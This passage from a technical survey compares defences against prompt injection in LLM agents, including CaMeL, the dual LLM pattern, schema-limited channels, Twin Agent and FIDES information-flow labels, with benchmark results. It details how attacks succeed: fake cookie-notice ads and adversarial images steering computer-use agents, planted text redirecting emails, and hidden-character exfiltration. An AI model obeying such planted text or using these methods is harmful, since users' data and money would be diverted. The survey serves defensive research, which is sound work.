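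A planner could add a branch for this case, but not for every case. For example, when a user asks an agent to fix failing software tests, the first error message determines which file to change, and each change affects the next error. Xiang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents must be able to replan.

It is less clear how often this matters. Chow and colleagues take their tasks from the WebArena benchmark and cite an earlier analysis of it. That analysis found that a program without a model could do 81% of the tasks, the other 19% needed a model to interpret text, and no task needed new steps from the data. For AgentDojo, Xiang and colleagues cite a count of 6 tasks out of 97 that need a new plan or new permissions.

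These numbers suggest that advance planning is enough for most work. Xiang and colleagues object that typical benchmark tasks have only three or four steps and that nothing breaks while the agent is working. The experience with Baya partly supports them. The tasks could in principle be planned in advance, but programs failed on rules that the sites hadn't documented. For instance, a shopping site might list the quantity as optional when someone adds an item to a wish list, then return an error if it is missing. So replanning seems necessary even for some simple tasks, while requests like "do what the email says" may be fairly rare.

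### What replanning gives back to the attacker

To replan usefully, the planner has to learn something about what happened. If the software gives it the raw error message or web page, any attacker text in it reaches the model that chooses tool calls, and the protection is lost. Xiang and colleagues criticize Progent for this reason, because it updates its rules during a task by showing a model unrestricted tool results.

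Baya's planner receives much less, only its own earlier program and an error message from the hand-built set of operations. The message can say that the quantity is missing, but must not contain a product review, a username or anything else from the site. The design depends on this rule, and Chow and colleagues assume that it holds. But many real services quote the faulty input in their error messages, and if an attacker wrote that input, the planner would read it.

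*Kaer* (2026) restricts the message further. It describes a system of several agents, some possibly malicious, in which an agent that fails can report only a condition from a fixed list, so the planner never reads a sentence that the agent wrote. If the list had ten conditions and the planner accepted three reports, a malicious agent could send at most 1,000 different combinations. The agent could still lie, perhaps by reporting that a good service is unavailable so that the planner chooses a worse one. Software checks the planner's new plan against the task's rules before the system accepts it.

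Retries can also leak private data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) discusses this criticism of CaMeL, a code-then-execute system that also tracks where values come from. If a private value determines whether a rule blocks the program, each failure reveals something about that value, and repeated retries reveal more.

In the billing example, even when the error message is short and genuine, something has to judge whether the new address the planner proposes is the legitimate replacement or a new and risky source of data. A simple rule can't easily tell. Xiang and colleagues would let a model decide, but show it only a structured description of the proposed change and none of the raw text. They accept that this gives up any formal guarantee, and aim instead to make easy attacks fail and difficult ones take a lot of effort.

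*ActGuard* (2026) drops the full plan, on the grounds that it can drift from what the task turns out to need. At each step, the agent predicts only which tools it might plausibly use next, and a later check compares its actual choice with the prediction. The agent can still choose a tool it didn't predict, so this approach is much more flexible than a fixed plan but doesn't guarantee control-flow integrity.

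### Planning computer use in advance

Advance planning is hardest for *computer-use agents*, which look at screenshots and then click and type. An email tool has a clear purpose, but a click might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. These agents normally look at the screen before every action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could work from a complete plan written before it sees the screen.

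One adaptation of CaMeL, for agents that read a screen, leaves out its optional rules about data. A planning model writes the program from the user's request. While the program runs, a separate vision model answers questions about the screen but can't change the program.

The planner follows a structure called *observe, verify, act*. Suppose the user wants the monthly weather forecast for Manchester. The planner has no information on whether a browser is open, so the program first has the vision model describe the screen (observe). A model then compares the description with a prediction, such as "a weather website is open", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN (verify). The interpreter uses the result to choose a branch, which might look for a search box and click it (act). The program then checks whether the screen changed, and can try something else if it didn't.

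The planner has to write a branch for every situation it thinks might occur, which makes the programs long. Foerster and colleagues compared them with CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo and with computer-use programs written without the special instructions:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use, basic instructions | Computer use, observe-verify-act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
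| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's answer | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

Roughly half the steps in the long programs are fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt, but they are worth having. On the same 60 tasks, with up to three attempts each, the agent completed 18.3% with basic instructions and 58.3% with observe, verify, act. Part of the improvement comes from telling the planner about routines common to many tasks, such as dismissing cookie notices.

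### What the success rates measure

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models and improves that of smaller models by up to 19%. Both figures come from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and were measured without any attacks. They use *pass@k*, which counts a task as solved if at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds.

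For most of the tests, the researchers first ran each model as an ordinary agent, once per task, with at most 15 steps. They then gave the planned agent the tasks that the same model had solved.

| Vision model | Tasks | Solved in 1 attempt | Within 3 attempts | Within 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 it had solved unprotected | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 it had solved unprotected | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
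| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 it had solved unprotected | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | All 339 that a script can check | 15.0% | 22.7% | not tested |

The last figure in the Claude row, 57%, is based on five attempts by the planned agent but only one by the unprotected agent. With one attempt each, the planned agent solved 28.4% of the 109 tasks that unprotected Claude had solved. The one-attempt comparison may be slightly unfair to the planned agent, because unprotected Claude would probably not have solved all 109 on a second attempt.

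Pass@k is an upper limit, since reaching it depends on someone recognising the successful attempt. For a task such as changing a font, the user can look at the result and try again. If the task is to send an email or pay a bill, a failed attempt may have done something the user can't undo.

More attempts also help less than they would if every attempt at every task were equally likely to succeed. At a 28.4% chance per attempt, five attempts would solve about 81% of the tasks, but they solved 56.9%. This suggests that the planner's attempts at some tasks nearly all fail. After twenty attempts, the planned agent with Claude had solved about 73% of the tasks.

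The 19% gain for small models is relative. The planned agent scored 29.0% on all 369 tasks and unprotected UI-TARS scored 24.4%, a difference of less than five percentage points. Both scores include 30 tasks that no script can check, which OSWorld counts as successes by default. The planned agent again had more attempts, three to UI-TARS's one. On a single attempt, it solved 51 of the 339 checkable tasks, while UI-TARS solved 60. The planned agent also had a stronger model to write its plans. So a small vision model can do well with a good planner and several tries, but the result doesn't show that planning in advance is better than looking at the screen.

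*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison. It tests COBRA, a later version of the design, against ordinary agents on 361 tasks, with up to five attempts for both kinds of agent. When Anthropic's Sonnet 5 did both the planning and the looking, COBRA completed 38.8% of the tasks, while an ordinary agent with the same model completed 51.0%. For Kimi K2.5, an open model, the figures were 25.5% and 42.1%. COBRA thus kept about three quarters of the ordinary agent's performance with Sonnet 5 and about three fifths with Kimi K2.5.

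Task success depends most on the quality of the planner. When Foerster and colleagues kept the same planner and changed the vision model, the success rate on one set of 60 tasks stayed between 65% and 68%. When they tried nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 and the weakest two solved 4 each. Weak planners left out fallbacks, and some wrote nearly the same plan every time, so further attempts rarely helped. These results give some reason to expect better models to reduce the loss of utility.

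### Branch steering

About 24 of the 40 branches in an average computer-use plan depend on what a model reports about the screen. If an attacker can make that report false, the interpreter may take a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*.

They demonstrated the attack with cookie notices. Many websites show one before a visitor can do anything else, so a typical plan includes a step that finds the notice and clicks to accept it. The attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The vision model mistakes the advertisement for the real notice and returns its position, so the agent makes the planned click on the advertisement and is taken to the attacker's site.

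Control-flow integrity is intact by the definition used here, because the attacker hasn't added a call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* says so explicitly about its own, similar system. Zingrillo and colleagues treat branch steering as a data-flow attack. The distinction may not matter much to the user. A plan with forty branches permits many more outcomes than the two calls in the schedule task, so control-flow integrity protects against less.

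A fixed plan still protects against many attacks, because an attacker can't add steps to it. An attacker needs only one false answer to send the agent to the wrong site or make the task fail. Stealing money requires a plan that already includes a payment, and the attacker typically has to falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that already both reads something and sends something.

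Foerster and colleagues tried two *redundancy checks* to catch false answers from the vision model. The first compares the model's answer with the DOM, the browser's structured record of the page's contents. The second also shows the screenshot to an independent model, usually from a different company.

| | Check against the DOM | Check with an independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Fake cookie notices flagged | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
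| Legitimate tasks wrongly flagged, over up to five attempts | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |

The detection rates aren't comparable, because the second check was tested against a harder attack. In a simple image advertisement, the DOM labels the area as an advertisement, and the first check can find that label. Some advertisements let the buyer supply web code, which an attacker can use to replace the label with one for a cookie notice. Most of the false alarms were about real cookie notices.

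The researchers also made an advertisement that looked like random noise but was tuned to the vision model. When the user wanted a database of natural products, the model instead pointed to a link for one particular drug and gave a plausible explanation. The attack passed the second check even at the check's strictest setting. Ten attacks and 17 tasks are too few for precise rates, but a check that misses about half the attacks and disrupts roughly a fifth of legitimate tasks is not a good main defence.

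Zingrillo and colleagues then built a larger test called STEER-Bench. On the attacks that other agents could run, branch steering and related attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against the earlier planned design, so planning alone gave almost no protection against them.

The proposed remedy, COBRA, has the planner attach limits to every branch before the agent looks at the screen, such as which sites the agent may contact there and which values it may send. Ordinary software then checks each outgoing web request and tool call against the current branch's limits. No attack on STEER-Bench succeeded, and COBRA kept 97% of the earlier design's utility when there were no attacks. However, the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if it breaks a limit in force at that moment, so the 0% success rate is mostly evidence that the software enforces its limits,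 and weaker evidence that the planner chose the right ones.

Limits also need enough detail. In a test on WASP, COBRA at first restricted only which sites the agent could contact, and all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded. When the researchers supplied a description of each site's operations, COBRA blocked all 14. Some values never appear in a request. If an online shop's checkout request contains only item numbers, COBRA has to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement can imitate the shop's price.

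## Keeping untrusted text from the model that calls tools

An agent that fixes its plan in advance can't react to much of what it finds, but one that reads raw results to replan lets attackers influence it again. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes an agent in which one model can choose tool calls one at a time without ever reading untrusted text, while a second model, which has no tools, reads that text.

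### Two models and a controller

In Willison's terms, the *privileged* model plans and calls tools, and the *quarantined* model reads untrusted data. The two can be copies of the same model. Ordinary software called the *controller* runs the tools and stores the results. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the idea as holding separate conversations, so that untrusted text in one can't affect the actions chosen in the other.

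Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller substitutes the email's text for the name, sends the request to the quarantined model, and stores the answer as VAR2. It notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. Finally, the privileged model has the controller display VAR2 to the user, having seen the variable names but none of the email's text.

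If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's inbox, the instruction reaches only a model that can't delete anything. This works even if the quarantined model is easy to fool, as long as the controller never passes that model's text to the privileged model. Willison worried that developers would mistakenly let that text through as they added features, and he called his solution "pretty bad".

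The user also reads text that an attacker may control. A corrupted summary could persuade the user to copy private data into a website, or include a link or image whose URL sends the data to the attacker. Willison recommends that assistants show only links matching an approved list, but software can't easily stop a user from believing a false summary.

### The wrong address

In the schedule task, the user has so far supplied John Doe's address. Suppose the user instead says that John has a new address, which is in his latest email. The privileged model can request these steps one after another:

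```
VAR1 = latest_email_from("John Doe")
VAR2 = ask_quarantined("Find John's new address", VAR1)
VAR3 = read_calendar(today)
VAR4 = ask_quarantined("Format this as a schedule", VAR3)
send_email(to=VAR2, body=VAR4)
```

The controller fills in the real address and schedule only when it runs the last call, so the privileged model can arrange the whole email without reading John's message, the calendar or the address.

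But John's email may contain someone else's text, such as a supplier's message that he forwarded. If the supplier planted an instruction there, the quarantined model may return the supplier's address as John's, and the agent will send the schedule to the supplier. This is a data-flow attack, because the agent makes the right calls but with the wrong address. Checking that VAR2 is a well-formed email address wouldn't stop it, because the supplier's address is also well-formed.

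In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits CaMeL's developers at Google DeepMind with finding this flaw in his design. In their example, the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in a file of meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can redirect the document. To counter this, CaMeL labels each value with its sources, so that software can block the email or ask the user about an unknown address.

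The damage also depends on what the quarantined model reads in each request. In the steps above, it reads John's email and the calendar in separate requests. If each request starts with an empty context, text in John's email can change the address but not the schedule, and the reverse is true for a planted calendar entry. If one request covered both, either text could change both values.

Some tasks require the quarantined model to read private and untrusted text together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that must use the user's recent messages to answer a question in an email. The quarantined model can extract the question, and the controller can search the inbox with it. But the quarantined model needs both the question and the search results to write the answer. An attacker's email could therefore influence what the agent searches for and then make the model put a private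 message in the reply, perhaps in characters that don't show on screen. The privileged model would have the reply sent without reading it.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses such agents with a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof. In its model of the dual LLM pattern, an injection can only corrupt an answer, not add a tool call. If a request passes untrusted text $u$ and private data $s$ to the quarantined model, the answer is $f(u,s)$, where the attacker chooses the function $f$. This worst-case assumption gives developers a reason to include as little private data as possible in any request that also contains untrusted text.

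Dongol counts a disclosure as a failure only if the attacker couldn't have learned the same thing from a reference agent that runs the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. For example, if the user lets the agent send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar doesn't count, but one that also obtains a password reset code does.

### One reader per document

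When one model reads many documents together, text in one of them can change how the model treats the others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a version of the dual LLM pattern that they call *map-reduce*, after a method of splitting up large computations. The "map" step gives each document its own quarantined model, and the "reduce" step combines the answers.

Suppose a user wants to send this month's invoices to the accounting department. One model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is one of these invoices. Software collects the files marked yes, and a second model, which can use tools, writes and sends the email. A malicious file can cause the first model to answer yes, but an attacker could do the same with a fake invoice. If the second model attaches the invoices without reading them, the malicious file can't make the agent send other private files.

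A hiring assistant can score résumés in the same way. One model derives criteria from the job advertisement, and an isolated model then scores each résumé against them. An applicant who hides instructions in a résumé can raise their own score but can't make the assistant reject everyone who worked for a certain company. This design protects the other applicants' scores more than it protects the employer, because an applicant who tops the list probably has everything they wanted.

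The employer may also want a written comparison. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have a privileged model write a sentence with blanks, such as one saying how many more years of experience the best candidate has than the others. Isolated models extract the years of experience from each résumé, and a program does the subtraction. The number may be false, but an applicant can't change the rest of the sentence.

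Map-reduce only suits tasks in which each document can be understood on its own. If one email arranges a meeting and a later one cancels it, a model that reads only the first will report a meeting that isn't happening. The reduce step can correct this only if the developer planned for dates and cancellations to be collected.

### Removing the user's text after use

The designs so far trust the user's request. In *context minimisation*, the software removes the request from the context once the agent has used it. This helps against malicious users and against malicious text that an innocent user has pasted from elsewhere.

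Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds text meant to obtain a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query for the latest offers. The software then deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from the offers alone.

An attacker can still affect whatever remains from the first step. In another example, a medical chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms, gets a diagnosis from a database or a doctor, and explains it to the patient. If the software deletes only the patient's message, the summary may still repeat planted text. Deleting the summary too would prevent the chatbot from tailoring its explanation to what the patient described. A third option is to record the symptoms in a form with no open-ended answers.

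Willison said he was "slightly confused" by the pattern from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. He understood it to work when the returned data can't include any text from the original request. The medical chatbot that keeps its summary wouldn't meet that condition.

### Numbers and choices instead of text

Variables let the privileged model move a value from one place to another, but not make a decision based on it. To choose the better-reviewed of two kettles, the model needs some information about the reviews. As an exception, Willison's original proposal lets the controller pass on the quarantined model's answer after checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

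*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2026) extends the exception into a general design. The quarantined model may send the privileged model whole numbers, decimal numbers, booleans (true or false) and choices from a list the developer has written. Free text may be passed only in variables that the privileged model can't read. The developer lists the permitted fields in a *schema*, and a feature that most model providers offer forces the quarantined model's output to match the schema.

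To see how much this restricts an attacker, suppose that the attacker completely controls the quarantined model. One boolean has two possible values, so it carries 1 bit of information. A choice among $k$ options carries $\log_2 k$ bits. If a schema has $n$ independent fields with $k_1,\dots,k_n$ possible values, its capacity is

$$\log_2(k_1k_2\cdots k_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 k_i \text{ bits}.$$

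Twenty booleans therefore carry 20 bits and allow $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ combinations. At seven bits per character, 20 bits can encode fewer than three characters of ordinary text.

Capacity measures how much an attacker can express, not how much harm they can do. If an agent pays an invoice whenever one boolean is true, an attacker needs to control only that bit to steal money. A number with no upper limit has no fixed capacity, since a long enough number could encode a paragraph. The privileged model would have to decode the paragraph to follow it, which seems unlikely, but Jacob and colleagues keep lists of values short to prevent such attacks. Developers should also limit the range of each number.

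It also matters whether the values can form words. For a coding agent that uses other people's software, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest showing the privileged model a formal description with method names of at most 30 characters. A 30-character name made of letters, digits and underscores can carry about 180 bits. Willison doubts this is safe, because a creative attacker might invent a name that suggests a harmful action.

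With a schema, untrusted data regains some influence over control flow. A false score can make the agent open a different web page or buy a different product, and unlike in a program with branches, there is no complete list of what the agent might do in response. But the attacker can only misreport facts the developer asked for and can't write a new request.

### Shopping, scheduling and bug fixing

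Jacob and colleagues built three agents that have to make decisions based on untrusted data.

For the shopping agent, the quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The two scores have 121 possible combinations, or about 7 bits. The privileged agent sees only the number of reviews and the median of each score. If five reviews have support scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, the median is 8, and it stays at 8 if an attacker changes one 9 to 0. An attacker who writes most of the reviews can still set the median.

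The scheduling agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of one-hour slots. The simulated week has 63 slots, so one slot carries about 6 bits of information and an ordered list of five carries about 30. The privileged agent compares the slots with the user's calendar, then either proposes other times or books the meeting. The meeting's description goes into the calendar as a variable.

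The bug-fixing agent needs a much larger schema. The quarantined model reads a bug report and returns one of 52 types of bug, an estimate of the scope of the fix, and a list of suspicious places in the code. Each place is recorded as a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles. In a project with 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each, a single place could have up to 8 billion values, or about 33 bits. A planning model then explores a clean copy of the code and writes three plans in ordinary language. A quarantined judge, which has read the bug report, compares the plans but returns only the number of the best one. The privileged agent carries out that plan.

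| Agent | Model | Utility without attacks, ordinary | Utility without attacks, protected | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (500 requests) | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling (100 meetings) | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (180 reports) | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros mostly confirm that the software works as designed, because each test used one fixed instruction that no schema could pass to the privileged agent. The shopping result needs the most caution. An attack counted as successful if the agent visited the right product's page but then bought something else. The planted review tried to order the agent to leave the page, but an attacker could try to do the same by making the quarantined model return low scores. Jacob and colleagues don't claim to stop this, since they treat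 false information as a separate problem from prompt injection.

The scheduling test also doesn't cover later requests. The outsider's description of the meeting stays in the calendar, which the privileged agent can read. When the user next asks for a meeting, text planted there could reach the privileged agent directly, unless the software still treats the description as untrusted.

The protected bug-fixing agent solved about a third fewer bugs than the ordinary one. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to how much ordinary-language explanations help in real bug reports. For example, a report might say what the program should have done, but the schema has no field for that. The researchers also had to test many versions of the schema on a separate set of bugs before settling on this one.

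So the method works well when a developer can list the relevant facts in advance, such as times or ratings. It is unsuitable for a good deal of programming and research, because the agent has to understand explanations that nobody anticipated.

### Short hints for long tasks

Some of the same researchers have since tried letting a little free text through. In *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), an *Explore Agent* reads the untrusted data but can't act. At each step, it may send a hint of at most 100 characters, or 200 in some tests, to a *Safe Agent*, which takes the actions and can't read the data.

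The Explore Agent also sees everything the Safe Agent has done so far, so a hint can leave out information the Safe Agent already has and supply only what it needs for its next action. For example, if the Safe Agent has already opened the right file, the hint may only need to identify which input causes the error. Hu and colleagues took the idea from residual coding, a compression technique that transmits only the difference between the real data and what the receiver could predict.

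Let $T$ be the trusted information, $U$ the untrusted data, $I$ the Safe Agent's history and $H$ the hint. An ordinary agent would choose the action $\pi(T,U,I)$, and the Safe Agent chooses $\pi_s(T,H,I)$. The ideal hint solves

$$\min_H\; D\bigl(\pi_s(T,H,I),\,\pi(T,U,I)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{length}(H)\le b,$$

where $D$ measures how different the two actions are and $b$ is the limit on the hint's length. The system doesn't actually calculate this minimum. A prompt asks the Explore Agent to send only missing information that is relevant to the task.

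This makes long tasks possible without a schema or a complete plan, because the Safe Agent can run a test, see it fail and get a new hint. Hu and colleagues tested the design on bug reports from SWE-bench, on AgentDojo, and on 60 customer-records and finance tasks from a benchmark called DecodingTrust-Agent. The attacks in these tests were fixed:

| Test | Model | Utility without attacks, ordinary | Utility without attacks, Twin Agent | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, Twin Agent |
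|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

A strict dual design fixed none of the SWE-bench bugs because the quarantined agent could pass nothing to the privileged agent, which therefore had no information about what was wrong. Allowing short hints through restored all of the lost utility.

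Hu and colleagues suggest that a shorter context may help the agent, but on AgentDojo it completed only one more task, 61 of 97 instead of 60. In the Slack workplace, utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, or from 19 tasks to 14, and a combined gain in the other three workplaces offset the loss. Slack tasks may suffer more because they often depend on exact details from messages and web pages.

To gain this utility, Twin Agent gives up the guarantee that no attacker's text reaches the model with tools. A hundred characters can carry about 650 bits, which is easily enough for an instruction. The design instead assumes that frontier models rarely obey injections this short. It also uses a language model to screen each hint for injections and includes a warning in the Safe Agent's prompt that hints are untrusted. Hu and colleagues call the result "secure-by-design" but acknowledge that it has "no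 formal guarantees", which is the more accurate description.

They tested the assumption with an adaptive attack on the bug-fixing agent. An attacking model spent up to 100 rounds improving each of 20 malicious hints. None made the Safe Agent take the harmful action in its next step. The researchers then planted text in bug reports to make the Explore Agent copy out the hints, which it did every time. Over complete tasks, the screening model let a malicious hint through in 57 of 232 cases, and the Safe Agent eventually took the harmful action in 11 of them, or 4.7% of all 232 cases.

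Hu and colleagues ran those 11 cases five more times each, and the attack never succeeded, so they conclude that the original failures were random. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the risk is negligible. If the attack had a 4.7% chance of succeeding in each run, it would still fail in all 55 runs about 7% of the time. And if the failures are random, an attacker can get more chances to succeed by filing more bug reports.

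When Hu and colleagues varied the limit from 50 to 200 characters, both utility and attack success tended to rise with it. The limit applies to each hint, not to the whole task, so an attacker who controls the Explore Agent could pass 4,000 characters to the Safe Agent over 40 steps. They didn't try to optimise an attack across several steps because it would have cost too much, so their results provide little evidence about instructions that arrive in pieces.

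## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

In the wrong-address example, the privileged model never reads the supplier's text, but the schedule still goes to the supplier. The controller fills in the address with no record that it came from an email outsiders may have written. *Information-flow control* adds this record. It attaches a label to every value, updates the labels when a program or a model combines values, and checks them just before a tool call takes effect. Dorothy Denning described the basic scheme for ordinary computer systems in 1976.

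### Two labels and how they combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. The *integrity* part is either trusted or untrusted. The *confidentiality* part is the set of people who may read the value. If a value $z$ comes from $x$ and $y$, it is trusted only if both $x$ and $y$ are, and its permitted readers are

$$R(z)=R(x)\cap R(y).$$

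For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

These rules don't depend on what the text says. A model may read five emails and use only one in its answer, but software can't reliably tell which one, so the answer takes its label from all five. This is cautious, and labels become more restrictive as an agent reads more.

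In the schedule task, suppose that a colleague named Priya may see everything in the user's calendar except a budget review, and that John Doe may see all of it:

| Value | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| John Doe's address, from the user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Sales meeting | Trusted | User, John, Priya |
| Budget review | Trusted | User, John |
| Invitation from an outsider | Untrusted | User, John, Priya |
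| Schedule written from the three entries | Untrusted | User, John |

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. A *trusted action* policy lets the agent make a consequential call only if trusted data led to it. A *permitted flow* policy lets a value go only to its permitted readers.

The email to John passes both policies, provided the first covers the choice of call and the recipient but not the body. The user's request determined the call and the address, and John may read the schedule. An email to an outsider fails because the outsider isn't a permitted reader. An email to Priya also fails, even if the budget review appears in the schedule only as "busy".

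The developer has to decide whether the body must be trusted too. If it must, the agent can't send any schedule that includes an outsider's invitation. If not, the planted entry can still change what John reads, because labelling false text doesn't correct it. An address taken from John's latest email would be untrusted, so the agent would have to stop or ask the user even if the address was genuine.

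Someone also has to assign the first labels. Costa and colleagues, who built FIDES, treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, which they can work out automatically. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the whole scheme depends on this step. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the text gets a trusted label. The released version of FIDES also treats a value with a missing label as trusted.

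### How CaMeL uses labels

CaMeL combines labels with the code-then-execute design. Its privileged model reads the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted version of Python. For John's new address, the program might be:

```
email = latest_email_from("John Doe")
address = ask_quarantined("Find John's new address", email)
entries = read_calendar(today)
text = ask_quarantined("Format this as a schedule", entries)
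send_email(to=address, body=text)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program. As Willison explains, it parses the code into a tree and evaluates each part itself, so it can keep track of which variables came from which others. CaMeL's labels, which its developers call *capabilities*, record a value's sources and who may read it. (In older security research, a capability is a token that gives its holder the right to use something.)

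When the second line runs, the interpreter marks `address` as derived from `email`. Before the last line runs, it looks up the policy for `send_email`. In Willison's example, the policy allows the call if the recipient is a known, trusted address and otherwise requires the user's approval. The interpreter would therefore prompt the user before sending an email to the supplier's address.

Only the privileged model needs to be good at planning and programming. The quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer, so the company that hosts the privileged model never receives the user's emails.

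CaMeL's policies can be more specific than the two basic ones. For instance, a bank could require an account number to come from its own list of payees. But *SPA* points out that security then depends on somebody writing a correct and complete policy for every tool. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about asking users to think about policies. He also worries that people who see too many requests for approval will start to accept them all.

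Narisetty and colleagues report that, in tests by CaMeL's developers using OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, and an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. No attack succeeded within the developers' threat model. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, add that AgentDojo did record two successful attacks. In one, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a document specified, which the developers consider out of scope. In the other, the agent only quoted a hotel review containing the text AgentDojo was searching for.

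Garby and colleagues also report a figure of about 67% for CaMeL, but theirs is the share of the 16 banking tasks it completed in their own runs with GPT-5.2, without attacks and with the policies switched off. With the policies on, it completed 37.5%.

### FIDES plans one step at a time

CaMeL's planner writes its program before any tool runs. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, so its planner can choose each call after seeing some of the earlier results.

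The simplest way to add labels to that loop is to give the whole conversation one label that combines the labels of every message. The first untrusted email then makes the conversation untrusted, and the trusted action policy blocks every consequential call that follows. FIDES avoids this by checking each field of a tool's result and replacing it with a variable name only if showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive. In their tests, Costa and colleagues applied this rule only to the integrity part of the label. In the schedule task, the planner would then receive the sales meeting and the budget review, because both are trusted, but only a variable name in place of the outsider's invitation.

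The planner then has two ways to use a hidden value. It can have a quarantined model process the value and store the answer in another variable, as in the dual LLM pattern. Or it can open the variable and read the text, which may contain an attacker's instructions. The conversation is then untrusted, and the policies block any action that requires trust.

A third option, between these two, is for the labels to also record a value's type, because a yes-or-no answer carries much less information than free text. If a user wants the agent to book a meeting when an email requests one, the planner can have the quarantined model answer only whether there is such a request. A policy may let the planner read that answer and still create the calendar event. Costa and colleagues did not test this option because, they say, most AgentDojo tasks don't need it.

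They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with one fixed attack. The table gives utility without attacks, and the average is a simple mean of the four workplaces. The last column leaves out cases that the benchmark wrongly counted as successes:

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
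| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

Hiding data doesn't stop every attack by itself, because the planner can open the variables that hold the data. The policy checks stop the rest, but also block many legitimate calls. These checks reduce FIDES's utility less than the ordinary agent's.

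With GPT-4o, average utility falls from 84.3% for the unprotected agent to 50.0%, which is more than the "modest" overall loss Costa and colleagues describe. Results improve with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model that made fewer mistakes with variables. With o1, FIDES scored only 6.3 percentage points below the ordinary agent, but neither agent had policy checks in that comparison, so the difference includes the utility lost by hiding data but not by refusing calls.

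A better model can't recover all of the loss. Costa and colleagues call a task *data dependent* if no single sequence of calls and final answer works for every possible content of the emails, files and other data. By their percentages, this applies to 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, including 7 of the 16 in banking and 9 of the 21 in Slack. Xiang and colleagues say only six tasks need a new plan or new permissions, probably because a program with branches can handle some data-dependent tasks. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

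The security of this approach depends heavily on how data is first labeled. In one task that the agent completed successfully, the user asked it to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The transactions' descriptions were hidden, but their amounts and dates were labeled trusted. The planner flagged a large payment as suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password, which the policy allowed. Costa and colleagues had labeled a field untrusted only if one of AgentDojo's attacks writes to it. At a real bank, whoever sends a payment also chooses the amount, so an outsider could have triggered the password change.

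### Asking the user less often

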